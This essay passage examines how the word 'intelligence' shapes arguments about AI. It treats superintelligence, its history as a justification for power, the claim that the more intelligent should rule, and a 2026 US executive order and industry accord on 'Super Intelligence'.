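The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that if an AI's intelligence far exceeds ours across the board, we will find it hard to instruct it sensibly, even if it is willing to follow instructions. A medieval king with a modern doctor could ask her to stop the plague, but it wouldn't occur to him to ask for antibiotics or fewer rats. Unlike the argument for danger, this argument requires a machine that is well ahead of us at nearly everything. If a program is brilliant only at chemistry, we can still tell it which illness we want to cure.

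The word "intelligence" can make promises about AI sound better than they are. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, quotes a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilization has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". They inferred that we can't predict what we might achieve once AI magnifies this intelligence, and that an end to disease and poverty is imaginable. Cave replies that the claim about civilization seems false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism, among other things we value.

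This argument could easily switch between two meanings of "intelligence". If the word includes patience, courage and kindness, then perhaps civilization is a product of intelligence, but AI that is good at science and programming may not magnify every part of it. If the word covers only the abilities such AI clearly has, then civilization also depended on qualities other than intelligence.

### A right to be in charge

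People have also used intelligence to justify power. Plato proposed that philosophers should rule, partly because they learn quickly and have good memories. According to Cave, this was radical at the time, but Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the existing order. He held that some people lack reason and are slaves by nature. He also thought that men should rule women, and humans other animals, because they have more reason.

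Cave says this way of thinking mattered less for much of the next two thousand years, when Europeans more often justified power by God's will or inheritance. It returned when they needed to justify conquering other continents. Colonisers claimed that the people whose land they took were too backward to govern themselves. In the nineteenth century, researchers tried and failed to prove such rankings by measuring skulls.

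Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", then tried to measure mental ability directly. He believed people were poor because they had inherited less of it, and he wanted them to have fewer children. Binet had designed his test to find children who needed extra help, but Terman and other American eugenicists turned it into a way of ranking everyone. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, used the results to rank what he considered races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter limits on immigration.

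Cave thinks this history helps to explain why people fear superintelligence. If we have learned to believe that the more intelligent are natural masters, we will expect intelligent machines to enslave us. He also repeats the observation that the people who warn most loudly of this danger are wealthy white men. The supposed link between intelligence and power has long protected their position. If machines become more intelligent than these men, the men must either hand over their privileges or give up the idea that intelligence justifies them.

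This may well explain some of the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A machine that could take control of a country wouldn't need a right to do so. Cave doesn't claim otherwise, and he doesn't want people to stop using the word "intelligence".

The argument from intelligence to authority would fail even if there were a perfect scale of intelligence with machines at the top. It also needs the premise that whoever is more intelligent ought to rule, which no measurement could establish. We don't accept that premise among people. A surgeon may know far better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she still needs his consent. It is usually sensible for him to take her advice, and it would often be sensible to take that of a machine better than any surgeon, but the machine would still have no right to operate on him against his will.

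People who object to machines being in charge therefore don't have to prove that machines can't be intelligent. If they base their objection on the restriction claim, they concede too much, because they imply that a truly intelligent machine would be entitled to rule them. Aristotle's argument for slavery likewise assumed that superior intelligence entitles some people to rule others. The best reply to it disputes that assumption as well as the claim that slaves were less clever than their masters.

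### "Superintelligence" in laws and agreements

In an argument, we can usually replace "intelligence" with a more specific ability. This is harder in a rule, because people have to follow its wording. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The sentence calling for the ban doesn't define superintelligence, but the introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

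This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it leaves the same choices open. Courts often apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", so vagueness alone wouldn't make a ban useless. But a ban on development has to apply before anyone has finished the machine, so regulators would have to predict how it would compare with every human. A company could also deliberately leave its machine bad at a few kinds of task, then argue that it didn't outperform people on "essentially all" tasks, even though it might be just as dangerous as a machine without those gaps.

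One could restrict specific abilities instead, such as designing viruses or breaking into computer systems. A reader commenting at the magazine Persuasion notes that someone would still have to decide which abilities matter and who enforces the limits. That is true, but we can test whether a program can break into computers without comparing it with all humans.

The United States government now uses the word differently. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the meaning an existing federal law gives to "artificial intelligence". That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that recommends films is therefore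 a Super Intelligence under the order, regardless of how good its recommendations are.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Only Congress could enact it, and Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. In the meantime, the term doesn't involve any comparison with humans.

Trump gave other reasons for the name. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he called the technology "superior intelligence" and said that "super" was the best and simplest word. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities". These reasons explain the choice of an impressive name but aren't evidence that the systems outperform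 people.

The name has also become a matter of loyalty. In October Trump wrote that anyone who used the old term was "THE ENEMY" to the White House. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that in November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Lawyers doubt that the commission has that power, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian report on an article in The Atlantic.

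On the day Trump signed the order, he and leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that the term refers broadly to AI in the accord too. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the companies' promises of internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. They apply to "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, and none involves comparing a machine with people.

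The missing definition therefore does little harm to the accord. An auditor can check whether a company's controls stop a model from hacking without deciding whether the model is superintelligent, though someone has to decide which models count as frontier models. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the companies' duties are clear but criticizes the accord for not explaining when or how the government may intervene.

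Confusion could arise if some people use "superintelligence" to mean machines that outperform people and others use it to mean simply AI. In the vocabulary that federal agencies now have to use, "super intelligence" has the second meaning, so a ban on it would cover spam filters. A politician could also truthfully announce that the country already has super intelligence, although no machine had done anything new. An official who wants to apply a rule about superintelligence first has to find out which meaning its author intended.

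The five claims need different things from the word:

| Claim | What "intelligence" has to mean | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will improve one another explosively | Ability to design better AI systems | Gains that don't shrink too quickly, and a link from design to other abilities |
| Superintelligent machines will be dangerous | A dangerous combination of abilities, such as planning, science and persuasion | The abilities must come together, and the machine must have a harmful goal or a harmful user |
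| Great intelligence can go with any goal | Skill at finding means to ends | Thinking about a goal must not by itself lead a machine to a better one |
| Superintelligence will solve human problems | The abilities that each problem requires | People must be able to ask for the right thing, and then cooperate |
| The most intelligent should be in charge | A ranking that includes people and machines | A moral premise that greater intelligence gives a right to rule |
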